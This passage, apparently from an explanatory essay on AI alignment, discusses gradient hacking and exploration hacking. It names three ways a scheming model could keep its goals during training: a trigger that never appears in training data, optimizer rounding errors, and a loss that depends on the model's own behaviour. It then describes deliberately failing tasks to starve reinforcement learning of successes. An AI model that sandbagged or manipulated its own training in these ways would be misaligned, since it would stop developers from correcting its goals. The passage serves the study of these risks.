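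The EleutherAI analysis leaves three ways for such an agent to survive. It could occupy a point from which no small change lowers the loss, for instance by misbehaving only in response to an input that never appears in training. It could exploit a weakness in the optimizer, such as rounding errors that make the calculated gradient wrong. The loss could also change in response to what the model does. The analysis describes a malicious agent of the first sort as unlikely in practice, but offers no rigorous proof. Conjecture's *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* argues that with ordinary training on fixed, independent examples, gradient hacking is extremely hard, and probably impossible if gradient descent works ideally. That view rests partly on failed attempts to build a toy gradient hacker, and its author admits that the failures could reflect a lack of ingenuity.

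Reinforcement learning is different because the model produces the answers it learns from. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck et al., 2026) presents evidence that a model that deliberately underperforms can resist reinforcement learning by limiting what it tries.

If the coding assistant deliberately fails every task of some kind, all its answers earn 0, and training has no successes to reinforce. In principle, a schemer could use this to keep training from changing its goal. But it would have to fail very consistently. If it slipped and solved the task once in 1,000 answers, 200 training steps like DeepSeek's would still include about 100 successes to reinforce. A loose bundle of heuristics would probably slip more often than that.
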